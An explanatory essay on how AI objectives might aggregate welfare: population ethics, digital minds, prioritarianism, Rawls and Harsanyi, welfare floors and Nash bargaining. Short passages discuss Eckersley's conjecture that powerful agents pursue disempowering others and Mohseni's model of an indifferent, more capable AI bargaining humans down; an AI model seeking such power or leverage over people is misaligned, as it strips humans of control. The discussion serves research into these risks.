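Thought experiments about impartiality might seem to offer a way to choose between total and average welfare. Nardo's *Aggregative principles of social justice* compares two of them. In the first, which Nardo takes from the philosopher William MacAskill and calls "Live Every Life Once", a planner expects to live every past, present and future life, one after another. In the second, Harsanyi's lottery, the planner has an equal chance of being each person.

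If the value of a series of lives is the sum of their individual values, a planner who will live every life in a population ranks populations by total welfare. Living a trillion lives at welfare 1 is then better than living ten billion at welfare 80. In the lottery, the planner lives only one life, with an expected welfare of 80 in the smaller population and 1 in the larger, and so ranks populations by average welfare.

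The match with the total rule is only rough, because people don't usually value long stretches of experience by adding up the parts. Many would rather have their best years last than first, and most would get less from reading *Moby Dick* a second time. A planner with such preferences might give up a vast number of similar, dull lives for a few varied and excellent ones. The lottery requires only that the planner maximise expected welfare, which is a more familiar assumption.

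But the lottery also assumes that the planner will exist whichever population is chosen. Huemer mentions a proposal by Torbjörn Tännsjö to compare the certainty of a barely good life with a small chance of a wonderful one and a large chance of not existing. If a trillion people could exist and only ten billion will, each has a 1% chance of a life at 80. If not existing counts as zero, that chance is worth 0.8, which is less than the 1 from a certain but barely good life, so this second lottery favours the total rule. The thought experiments make the rules easier to picture, but they don't provide an independent reason to prefer one, because the result of each is determined by how it treats existence.

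### Objectives that leave comparisons open

Eckersley argues that these theorems apply to any AI system whose objective is complete, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes. An objective written as a utility function is complete. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result still gives every outcome a score, and the people who give the feedback may make choices that conflict in the same way. Mixing total and average welfare also fails, because weights that seem reasonable for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant in a much larger one.

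The theorems apply only to rankings of populations. A reward model that scores chatbot replies ranks populations only if its scores guide decisions that affect who will exist. Even then, different rules may lead to the same decisions in practice. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that, given the facts about the climate, every population rule leads to the same policy. Eckersley answers that even modest decisions about health care or criminal justice can involve the same conflicts, and that a long series of small decisions can have large effects.

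He proposes a partial order, which can leave some comparisons open. One version, based on an idea of John Broome's, treats the critical level as vague. If it lies somewhere between 0 and 5, one population counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every level in that range. L scores higher than K at level 0, by 200 million to 100 million, but K scores higher at level 5, so the comparison is open. The comparison between K and N is open too. N still ranks above L and M because all three are the same size.

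Two of the four conditions, dominance addition and quality, are open in this example, meaning they are neither satisfied nor violated. Eckersley proves that any cycle of this kind must leave at least two conditions open, unless we reject one outright. If dominance addition, inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance all held, transitivity would make N definitely better than K, so the quality condition would be false rather than open. The same reasoning applies if we try to leave any other single condition open.

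He also considers an objective that gives the probability that one outcome is better than another. If n conditions form a cycle, at least one must then have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. The correct ranking, whatever it is, violates at least one of the four conditions here, so their probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or higher.

A partial order represents the disagreement more accurately, but the system still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and he admits that none of these is ideal. If the system treats open comparisons as ties, it could switch from planning for N to planning for K, and then from K to L, because both comparisons are open, even though it definitely ranks L below N. To avoid this, it would have to take account of its earlier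 choices.

Arrhenius doubts that leaving comparisons open is justified. He asks why, if we can compare people's welfare, a population with very high welfare should be incomparable with one whose members have barely good lives. One possible answer is that we are uncertain how good a life must be to improve the world. Eckersley adds a practical reason for leaving comparisons open. He argues that there is no political consensus on which condition to give up, so it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful system.

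He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their objectives will almost always try to disempower others if those objectives are open-ended, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only when others threaten many different goals. But power is useful for many goals, so an agent unsure which goal is right could still want more of it.

### Minds that can be copied

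Human populations change slowly, so a utilitarian government has little opportunity to create a trillion barely happy people. Conscious software would make the problem more pressing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that digital minds could copy themselves as fast as anyone could build or buy the hardware. They might also be cheap to run and think thousands of times faster than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A planner who maximised only total welfare would give all resources to the digital minds and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful.

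Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. A forum reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that they conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that together outweigh a human because of their numbers. The difference affects which remedies could work. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 limits what each individual can claim, but a thousand copies can still claim a thousand times as much. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so a total rule would count both runs.

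The other population rules would treat copies differently. Under a critical-level rule, mass-producing minds with barely good lives would make the world worse. Under the average rule, adding copies would improve the world only if they were happier than average, but the rule also implies that a world with a single blissful mind would be better than one with billions of slightly less happy people.

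*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Assuming that the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would have as much collective capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Most respondents doubted that individual digital minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would account for much of that total in the first decade, which suggests that how many digital minds there are is a more immediate issue than how much welfare each can have. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

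Digital minds would also create problems for people who reject utilitarianism. If digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, Shulman and Bostrom argue, their rapidly growing population could exhaust the budget or push the payment below what a human needs to live on. They suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By the total rule, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and it could still leave humans extremely rich because digital minds might create so much wealth. The compromise is attractive to anyone unsure which rule is right. But maximising the total would still favour taking the humans' 0.01%, so humans would need a lasting guarantee that the majority would keep to the deal.

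### Counting only people who already exist

Eckersley notes that designers who try to avoid these problems by combining only the preferences of people alive now may already be committed to a person-affecting view. On this view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, morality is about making people happy, not about creating additional happy people.

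A strict version of that view is hard to accept. As Huemer points out, it would count a policy as an improvement if it slightly benefited everyone alive today and created ten billion people who lived in constant agony. Those people would otherwise have had no welfare at all, so the policy wouldn't make them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom add that, on this view, we would have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight, or hold that we should avoid creating miserable lives but needn't create happy ones.

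Training on human comparisons gives future people only as much weight as the annotators give them. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 living people one point each and takes five points from each of 10,000 future people. The total rule counts this as a loss of 49,000 points. If only living people's preferences count, the policy goes ahead unless their concern for future people outweighs their own gain of 1,000 points. Harsanyi and Dworkin recommended leaving out preferences about other people, which would exclude that concern too.

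If a system instead counted people as they came into existence, the incentive to create supporters would be much stronger once minds could be copied. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society will have to either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. They mention the option of making people share their voting power with their copies, so that someone who made a thousand copies would have only one vote to divide among them.

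## Rules that give priority to the worse off

Total and average utilitarianism both choose policy A, which gives three people utilities of (10, 9, 1), over B (8, 7, 3) and C (4, 4, 4). Other rules give priority to people who are badly off, such as person 3 under A.

Maximin selects C because it ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person is. It therefore treats (4, 4, 4) and (4, 100, 100) as equally good. *Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2024) notes Amartya Sen's objection that this violates the strong Pareto principle. Leximin avoids the violation by breaking ties according to how well off the next worst-off person is.

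Prioritarianism is less extreme. A gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller gain to someone worse off. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) describes the method as applying a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's well-being, then adding up the results. The square root, which changed the choice from A to B in an earlier example, is one such function. Prioritarianism goes further than the utilitarian point that money usually does more good for poor people, because it gives priority to the worse off even when two people would benefit by the same amount.

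### Priority and equality

Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, uses an example from Thomas Nagel to distinguish prioritarianism from egalitarianism. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. In the city the disabled child could get special treatment, and in a suburb the healthy child would flourish. Parfit sets the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Total well-being is therefore higher in the suburb, at 34 compared with 30. Parents who choose the city anyway might have the egalitarian reason that it narrows the gap between their children, or the prioritarian reason that help is more urgent for a child who is badly off.

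A prioritarian would think the disabled child's claim just as strong if the child had no healthier sibling. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, face what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. Suppose a disaster under policy A lowers persons 1 and 2 to person 3's level, changing the utilities from (10, 9, 1) to (1, 1, 1). Nobody gains, but the inequality disappears, so egalitarians have to count the disaster as an improvement in one respect. Prioritarians don't, because they object to person 3's low level and not to the gap between people.

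Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can say that levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this isn't enough, because we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin accepts the implication that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, although he wouldn't blind anyone. His essay *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians needn't abandon or seriously revise their view. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

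The two views also require different information. Adler and Norheim point out that prioritarians accept separability, so they can ignore anyone whom a decision doesn't affect. Egalitarians reject it, so they also need to know how well off the unaffected people are. Prioritarians and many egalitarians, unlike utilitarians, accept the Pigou-Dalton condition, under which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else.

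### Choosing how much priority to give

Economists often use a family of rules with a single setting, g. A person with utility u contributes

u^(1−g) / (1−g)

and the rule adds up everyone's contributions. All utilities must be positive. With g = 0, the contributions are just the utilities, so the rule is the sum. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of u takes its place. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying utilities, so this setting gives Nash welfare. As g increases, the lowest utility dominates the total. At g = 5, person 3 accounts for 95% of policy B's score, and for any two outcomes there is some setting beyond which the rule agrees with leximin.

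In the example, the best policy changes from A to B between g = 0.4 and g = 0.5, and from B to C between g = 4 and g = 5. People who disagree a good deal about how much priority to give the worse off could therefore still agree on B.

By choosing g, a designer decides how much one person's gain counts relative to another's. A small gain counts 2^g times as much as the same gain for someone twice as well off. With g = 3, it is worth taking up to eight points from one person to give one point to someone half as well off, as long as the amounts are small.

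In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how much a person would keep if someone equally well off could gain without limit at their expense. With g = 2, each person's contribution is −1/u, so if both start at a utility of 10, the total is −0.2. However much one person gains, their contribution can only rise from −0.1 towards 0. The other's contribution therefore can't fall below −0.2 without lowering the total, which means they keep a utility of at least 5. In general, the share a person keeps is 2^(1/(1−g)) when g is above 1. When g is 1 or less, they can lose everything, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider hard to defend.

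| g | Weight of a small gain for someone half as well off | Share kept if one other person gains without limit | Share kept if 99 others do | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | A |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% | B |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 1% | B |
| 3 | 8 | 71% | 10% | B |
| 5 | 32 | 84% | 32% | C |

The protection gets weaker as the number of people who could gain increases. With g = 3 and a hundred million users, one person could lose 99.99% of their utility if everybody else gained enough. A value of g that seems generous in a two-person example may protect individuals very little in a large system.

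Surveys offer some guidance on g. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite one survey of students with an average of 2.9 and another of people in Ontario with an average of 3.27. But those surveys asked about income, so the averages don't apply directly to utilities. If utility is the square root of income, a g of 3 for income corresponds to a g of 5 for utility, which would change the choice in the example from B to C. How g is described also matters. A g of 2 seems extreme if it means taking four dollars from someone to give one to a person half as rich, but moderate if it means that no one has to give up more than half of what they have for one other person's sake.

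In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefansson argue that reasonable views about small inequalities commit prioritarians to extreme views about large ones. Suppose two people are equally well off, and a prioritarian planner would refuse to take 10 points of wellbeing from one to give the other 11, whatever level they started from. Each further 11 points gained must then be worth less than ten elevenths of the previous 11, so even an unlimited gain has finite value. Each further 11 points lost matters at least a tenth more than the previous 11, so the planner must refuse to take 100 points from one person however much the other would gain.

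A prioritarian can avoid this by accepting the small trade when people are well off. With g = 3, the planner accepts it for two people at 10,000 and refuses it for two people at 200. But the table shows a similar difficulty within the family, because every guarantee to one person also limits how much anyone else's gain can count. With g = 3 and both people at 10, no benefit to one could justify reducing the other to 7.

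The choice of zero also matters. If we add 20 to everyone's utilities, the best policy at g = 5 changes from C to B, because a three-point gap matters less at 20 than at 1. Another family of rules adds up −e^(−αu), where α sets the strength of priority, and gives the same ranking wherever zero is set. But it caps each person's possible loss at a fixed number of points instead of a share of their utility, so people who start with no more than that number can lose everything.

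*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses the first family to decide how many questions an AI assistant should ask before it produces something. Questions take effort, but guessing favours people with common tastes. The paper uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as likes and the rest as dislikes. A user's utility is 10, minus 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. The best number of questions was four at g = 0, nine at g = 5 and all ten at g = 10. Asking all ten gives every user a utility of exactly 7, while stopping at four gives a higher average but does less for people with unusual tastes.

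In the researchers' theoretical model, giving more priority to the worse off (a higher g) can at first raise the best number of questions to ask, but that number eventually falls to zero. The model penalizes a question as much as a wrong guess, so asking about everything leaves everyone with nothing.

### Rawls's original position

The best-known argument for putting the worst off first comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagines an "original position" in which people choose the principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents, religion or goals. He argues that whatever they agree on is fair because nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they want as much as they can get of the "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income,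 which are useful for almost any plan of life. Rawls concludes that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, then adopt the difference principle, which requires economic inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

Harsanyi's imaginary chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, is in much the same position as people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but maximises average utility. Rawls denies that people behind the veil have any basis for assigning probabilities, and he argues that they should compare the worst that could happen to them under each set of principles. He says this is sensible when there is no secure way to estimate probabilities, when the safest option is good enough that further gains matter comparatively little, and when every other option could turn out intolerably. He later said that his argument depends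 mainly on the last two conditions.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin is an irrational way to make decisions. In his example, someone in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago to start an excellent one. The plane might crash, so maximin requires them to stay, however safe the flight and however good the new job. Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. When people choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses, they show which result they think is at least as likely. Someone who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that assumption.

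The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that examples like the flight show only that maximin is often irrational. Rawls said it isn't a suitable general guide to choices under uncertainty. But people behind the veil choose once, for life, and can't renegotiate. Even someone who enjoys risk might be born into a repressive society that gives them few risks to take, so they have reason to secure their freedom first. Rawls thought anyone who would risk freedom of conscience for a chance of extra income didn't understand what it means to have serious convictions.

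This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't require maximin. Suppose one society gives all 1,000 members a utility of 10, and another gives 999 members 11 and one member −2,000. The averages are 10 and 8.99, so Harsanyi's chooser also prefers the safe society. If the unlucky person gets −500 instead, the second society's average is 10.49, and Harsanyi's chooser takes the risk. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree only when the worst outcome is bad but not bad enough, given its probability, to outweigh everyone else's gains. Rawls's second and third conditions rule out many such cases.

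Rawls also argues, without relying on a theory of gambling, that people behind the veil must choose principles they could sincerely accept wherever they ended up. It is hard to accept a poor life willingly when the only reason for it is to give more to people who already have more. Harsanyi replies that if an ancestor had voted for absolute priority to the worst off, anyone who lost a life-saving drug or an education as a result could reasonably object too.

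In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls said that maximin as a standard of fairness and as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the standard that don't rely on the rule. The plane example is therefore less damaging than it looks. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) likewise argues that Rawls was expressing a moral ideal of reciprocity among autonomous people and Harsanyi one of impersonality, so neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the result as a standoff. The argument for maximin isn't compelling, but it shows that the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

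De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that the original position can support a rule only if the rule doesn't depend on which person gets what, and in which circumstances. It therefore can't support Diamond's case for flipping a coin to allocate a single dose of medicine. Someone who doesn't know which patient they are has a one-in-two chance of the dose whether the planner flips a coin or gives it to person 1.

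### What Rawls's principle applies to

Harsanyi also tested maximin on moral decisions. In one case, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin gives absolute priority to the worse-off patient, so the one with cancer gets the antibiotic. In another case, a costly treatment would very slightly help one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. Maximin requires the treatment regardless of how many people lose out or how much they lose.

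Rawls replied that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and that it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi found this defence inept, because a government that divides a medical budget faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. He is right that the number of people can't determine whether maximin applies. But Rawls's principle differs from maximin over utilities in other ways.

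The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement, *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, explains that the difference principle covers income, wealth and positions of power. The principle governs the design of economic institutions, and only after basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure. "The least advantaged" are a class, such as unskilled workers, rather than the individual with the lowest utility. The supplement also explains that Rawls leaves care for people with serious disabilities to other principles. This answers Harsanyi's examples, though Rawls did not specify those principles.

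A system that picks the reply with the highest minimum utility keeps very little of Rawls's theory. It would count a rich user whom no reply can please as worst off, rather than a poor user who is easily satisfied. Measured by primary goods, the poor user would be worse off. The system would also have to estimate how satisfied people are, whereas one attraction of primary goods is that anyone can check how much income people have. And nothing would protect a user's freedom of conscience, which Rawls puts ahead of any economic gain. An approach closer to his would ask which general policy for the system gives the poorest class of users the best prospects, once everyone's basic liberties are secure. So it is a mistake to cite Rawls in support of maximin over utilities, though the rule may have other merits.

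### Letting one person decide

Under maximin, whoever is worst off decides the result, even if they have very little at stake. Suppose a fourth person joins the example who dislikes every policy, with utilities of 0.5 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.3 under C. Maximin now selects A instead of C, which gives the newcomer 0.2 points more and Person 3 three points less. Leximin and the u^(1−g) family at g = 5 also select A, while the product selects B.

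Maximin also rewards people for understating how much they would get from the options they dislike. In the original example, person 1 likes A best and gets only 4 from C. If person 1 says that B and C are worth 0.5 to them, A has the highest minimum and wins. One person among a million can also change the result under a sum, but they usually have to exaggerate enormously. Under maximin, they only have to report a lower number than everybody else for the options they want to block.

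Unintentional errors cause a similar problem. When a system estimates a million people's utilities, the person with the lowest estimate is quite likely to be someone whose utility it has badly underestimated. Developers can reduce the effect by averaging over groups, as Rawls does with classes. But the result then depends on how they define the groups, and people who are badly off within a comfortable group lose their priority.

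Maximin only requires that utility levels be comparable between people, while prioritarianism also requires comparable gains and, in the u^(1−g) family, a meaningful zero. Harsanyi granted that this makes maximin a useful approximation in work on taxes and income distribution. But maximin still depends on knowing who is worst off, and rescaling one person's utilities can change who that is.

A moderate g avoids the worst of these results, because large losses to other people can outweigh a small gain to the worst-off person. But it is less simple than maximin, and any g above zero can still conflict with what everyone prefers under risk, for the reasons Harsanyi gave. Developers could also give chosen groups extra weight, but this has less effect as priority to the worst off gets stronger. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a similar family of rules to decide whose feedback to collect,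 and describes a case in which group weights make no difference once that priority is strong enough.

### Welfare floors

A common compromise is to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the sum above it. In the example, a floor of 3 rules out A and selects B. Rawls considered a similar economic rule, which maximises average utility after protecting basic liberties, opportunities and a decent social minimum. He conceded that such "mixed conceptions" are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. If the worst position under a rule is tolerable, a person behind the veil no longer has an overriding reason to reject it.

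Rawls's main reply appeals to reciprocity. Once everyone is above the floor, further gains to the rich can come at the expense of the poor, who may come to feel that they are not really members of society. This worry seems serious for an economy in which people spend their whole lives, but weaker for the tone of a chatbot's replies. Rawls also objected that people will never agree on where the floor should be, while the difference principle sets the minimum by itself.

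That practical objection is at least as important for AI. Raising the floor from 3 to 3.1 changes the choice from B to C and lowers the total from 18 to 12, and no policy in the example meets a floor of 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising the sum under floors is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum in which only people held exactly at their floor can get extra weight. Meeting one such person's floor can leave everyone else much worse off, and removing that person from the data moves the result back towards the utilitarian one. Developers who adopt floors therefore have a reason to leave out the people the floors are meant to protect.

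A floor also gives no priority to people just above it. With a floor of 3, utilities of (12, 12, 3) rank above (9, 9, 8) because their sum is one point higher. Replacing the sum with the u^(1−g) family would reverse that ranking for any g of 0.3 or more, but the developer would then have to justify both a floor and a value of g.

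## Nash welfare and bargaining

Nash welfare (the product of people's utilities) gives some priority to the worse off, and it also has a justification from bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should agree on when they can cooperate in several ways but prefer different terms. He assumed that they are equally skilled at bargaining, know each other's preferences, and can agree on lotteries between options. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback, and economists call this pair of fallbacks the disagreement point.

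### Nash's solution

Nash required four things of the agreement:

- No other available option is better for both people.
- If the options are symmetric, so that swapping the two people's utilities gives the same set of options, both get the same utility.
- Removing options that the two wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the agreement. (This condition is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of that name.)
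- The agreement doesn't depend on the units in which we write either person's utility.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the option with the greatest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two people's utilities at the disagreement point. With more people, the rule multiplies everybody's gains.

To prove this, Nash took the option with the greatest product and rescaled the utilities so that each person gains 1 from it. No available option can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and otherwise gave the first option would have a product above 1. Suppose the two people could choose any option in a large symmetric region where the gains add up to at most 2. By the first two conditions, they would agree on a gain of 1 each. Their actual options lie within that region and include this one, so by the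 third condition the agreement stays the same.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. The product of their gains in utility is greatest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56 and a sum of 18. Tripling all of Jack's utilities triples both products, so the first trade still has the greater product. But it would now also have the greater sum, 27 compared with 26.

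Moving a person's zero can change which policy has the greatest product. Suppose policies A, B and C give three people utilities of (10, 9, 1), (8, 7, 3) and (4, 4, 4). If everyone's fallback is 0, B has the greatest product. If person 3's fallback is −3 instead, the products are 360, 336 and 112, and A wins. If it is 2.8, person 3 would rather have no agreement than A, and C beats B by 19.2 to 11.2. The theorem that derived the product from proportional comparisons took each person's zero as given. Bargaining theory uses the person's fallback as the zero, but this means that people with worse fallbacks get worse agreements.

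### One dollar and two dollars

Suppose Alice and Bob can have a dollar if they agree on how to split it, and that each person's utility is the money they get. Every split has the same total utility, so a planner who adds up utilities is indifferent between them. The product of their utilities is 0.25 for an even split, 0.24 for a 60–40 split, and zero if one person gets everything, so maximizing it gives the even split. Bob can't do better by claiming to value money ten times as much as Alice does, since that would multiply every product by ten and leave their ranking unchanged.

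He would do better if Alice were cautious. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works out the case where one person's utility is the square root of their share. Maximizing the product of utilities then gives that person only a third, because each extra cent is worth less to them the more they have, so they will settle for less. Maximizing the sum would give them only a quarter.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by replacing Nash's third condition with the requirement that better opportunities for a person never leave that person worse off. Nash's solution can violate this requirement. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose between utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or any lottery over these. The product of their utilities is highest at (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes available, Bob can get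 more than before at any given level for Alice, yet the product is now highest at (100, 70), so he drops to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain, and here both would get about 77.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also seem less fair than Nash's. Suppose Alice and Bob have two dollars to share, but Alice can get at most $1 while Bob could get both. Nash's solution gives them $1 each, just as it would if Alice could get both dollars too. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each of them two thirds of their maximum, which is about $0.67 for Alice and $1.33 for Bob. Alice gets a third of a dollar less than under Nash's solution because Bob's maximum is higher than hers. This assumes that they get nothing if they disagree. If each could take a dollar without the other's permission, the fallback would be $1 each, and both solutions would give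 them that amount.

The result also depends on whether the list of options is complete. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob share some tokens that are worth more to Bob. Both solutions split the tokens, although Alice and Bob would each be better off if Bob took them all and paid Alice. Nash had already covered the case where people can pay each other. His solution then picks the trade with the greatest total value and splits the profit equally. If Bill and Jack's utilities were amounts of money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and each would gain 9.

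### A weighted sum found afterwards

Once we know which option has the greatest product, we can describe the choice as maximizing a weighted sum. A small improvement for one person raises the product by a fraction equal to the improvement divided by that person's current gain, so each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain. For policy B, the weights are 1/8, 1/7 and 1/3, and the weighted sums are 2.87 for A, 3 for B and 2.40 for C.

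But these weights depend on which options are available. At B, person 3 counts about 2.7 times as much as person 1. If B is withdrawn and lotteries are allowed, the product is greatest for a lottery with a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of C, with expected utilities of about (7.9, 7.2, 2.1). Person 3 now counts 3.8 times as much as person 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. Harsanyi's premises rule out both this change of weights and a strict preference for a lottery over each of its possible results. The weights also don't explain every choice, since for the dollar they are equal and all the splits tie.

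Garrabrant (2022) uses this connection to argue for the product in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*. The essay opens a series on "geometric rationality", which recommends maximising the geometric average of people's utilities (the product raised to the power 1/n for n people) instead of the ordinary average. Both the sum and maximin require a common scale, and Garrabrant thinks choosing that scale is the hardest part of the problem. On some scales a utility monster dominates the sum, and on others a grouch whose utility is always close to zero dominates maximin. Neither can dominate the product, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change which option maximises it.

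If we rescale everyone's utilities so that each person gets 1 from the option with the greatest product of utilities, that option also has the greatest average and the greatest minimum on the new scale. Garrabrant first claimed that this property picks out the Nash solution almost uniquely. After a reader questioned the proof, he restricted the claim to cases where everyone ends up with the same rescaled utility.

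The result doesn't show that this scale is the right one. Suppose a planner has one dose of painkiller, which is worth 100 to a patient in agony and 1 to a patient with a headache, and going without is worth 0 to either of them. If p is the first patient's chance of getting the dose, the expected utilities are 100p and 1 − p. Their product is greatest when p is one half, so a planner who maximizes it would flip a coin. Garrabrant suggests that we might want to use the product for fairness even if we could compare people's utilities. But in this case, most people who could make the comparison would give the dose to the patient in agony.

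*Total utilitarianism is fine* also objects that utilities already include people's attitudes to risk. If people's utility is linear in money, they like a coin flip for the whole dollar as much as a certain 50 cents, so insisting on an even split goes beyond what they want. This objection has some force against multiplying utilities in each final outcome, but Garrabrant multiplies expected utilities, which makes the coin flip exactly as good as the even split. Maximizing that product does rule out giving Alice the dollar without giving Bob a chance at it.

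### Threats and power

Under Nash's solution, nobody ends up below their fallback. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested a similar guarantee by having a language model represent three groups, each with a fallback payoff. With GPT-4.1, 15 of the 24 offers passed when a majority was enough, and all of them made some group worse off. When all three representatives had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. In 60 later games with another model, vetoes again blocked every harmful offer, but the groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement only six times. That rose to 31 when the proposer could see how many groups each plan would help. Nash's theory assumes that people find the best agreement, which a veto alone doesn't ensure.

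More seriously, the fallback can reward people for being able to hurt others. Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting the dollar again, but Bob can destroy $20 of Alice's savings at no cost to himself, and will do so if they don't agree. An agreement leaves Alice $20 above her fallback even if she gets none of the dollar, so maximizing the product of their gains gives Bob all of it. Kalai-Smorodinsky leaves her about 5 cents. If Alice can also pay Bob from her savings, maximizing the product requires her to give him another $9.50.

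Nash's 1950 paper excluded such cases by assuming that neither person can affect the other without consent, but his 1953 version allowed for threats. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that an agreement can therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides while leaving the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni models humans and AI as bargaining over resources. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans or need their work, but makes them ten times as productive with the same resources. Humans then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get more than that only if the AI would lose over a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources if bargaining broke down. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that humans will lose this leverage as AI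 becomes more capable.

Rawls thought that terms can't be just if they reflect people's power to threaten each other. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his requirement that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time". The veil of ignorance does this by hiding from people what power they have. Terms don't become fair just because powerful companies or countries would reject an agreement that offers them less than they could get alone, though this explains why real agreements reflect power and may justify some concessions to get an agreement at all.

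Animals, small children and future people cannot withhold anything or retaliate. Their fallback is whatever others would do to them without an agreement, so any improvement on bad treatment counts as a gain from the agreement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for having a language model simulate a negotiation among everyone involved in a situation, treating people as present even if the story says they are absent. This includes absent people in the negotiation, but the model still has to determine what would happen to them if the negotiation failed.

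### Choosing a different fallback

A designer can instead choose a disagreement point that threats don't affect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider several for bargaining between moral theories that one person finds partly convincing. Nothing happens if moral theories fail to agree, so somebody has to stipulate the disagreement point. Their suggestions include the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and picking a theory at random and following the option it ranks highest.

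The random method also works for people. In the example, persons 1 and 2 favour A and person 3 favours C, so picking someone at random and choosing their favourite gives expected utilities of (8, 7.33, 2). With these as the fallback, the product of people's gains is greatest for a lottery with a 37% chance of A and a 63% chance of B. Person 3's expected utility is then 2.26, down from 3 when everyone's fallback was zero. Bob couldn't gain by threatening Alice under this method, but people who share a favourite with many others have an advantage.

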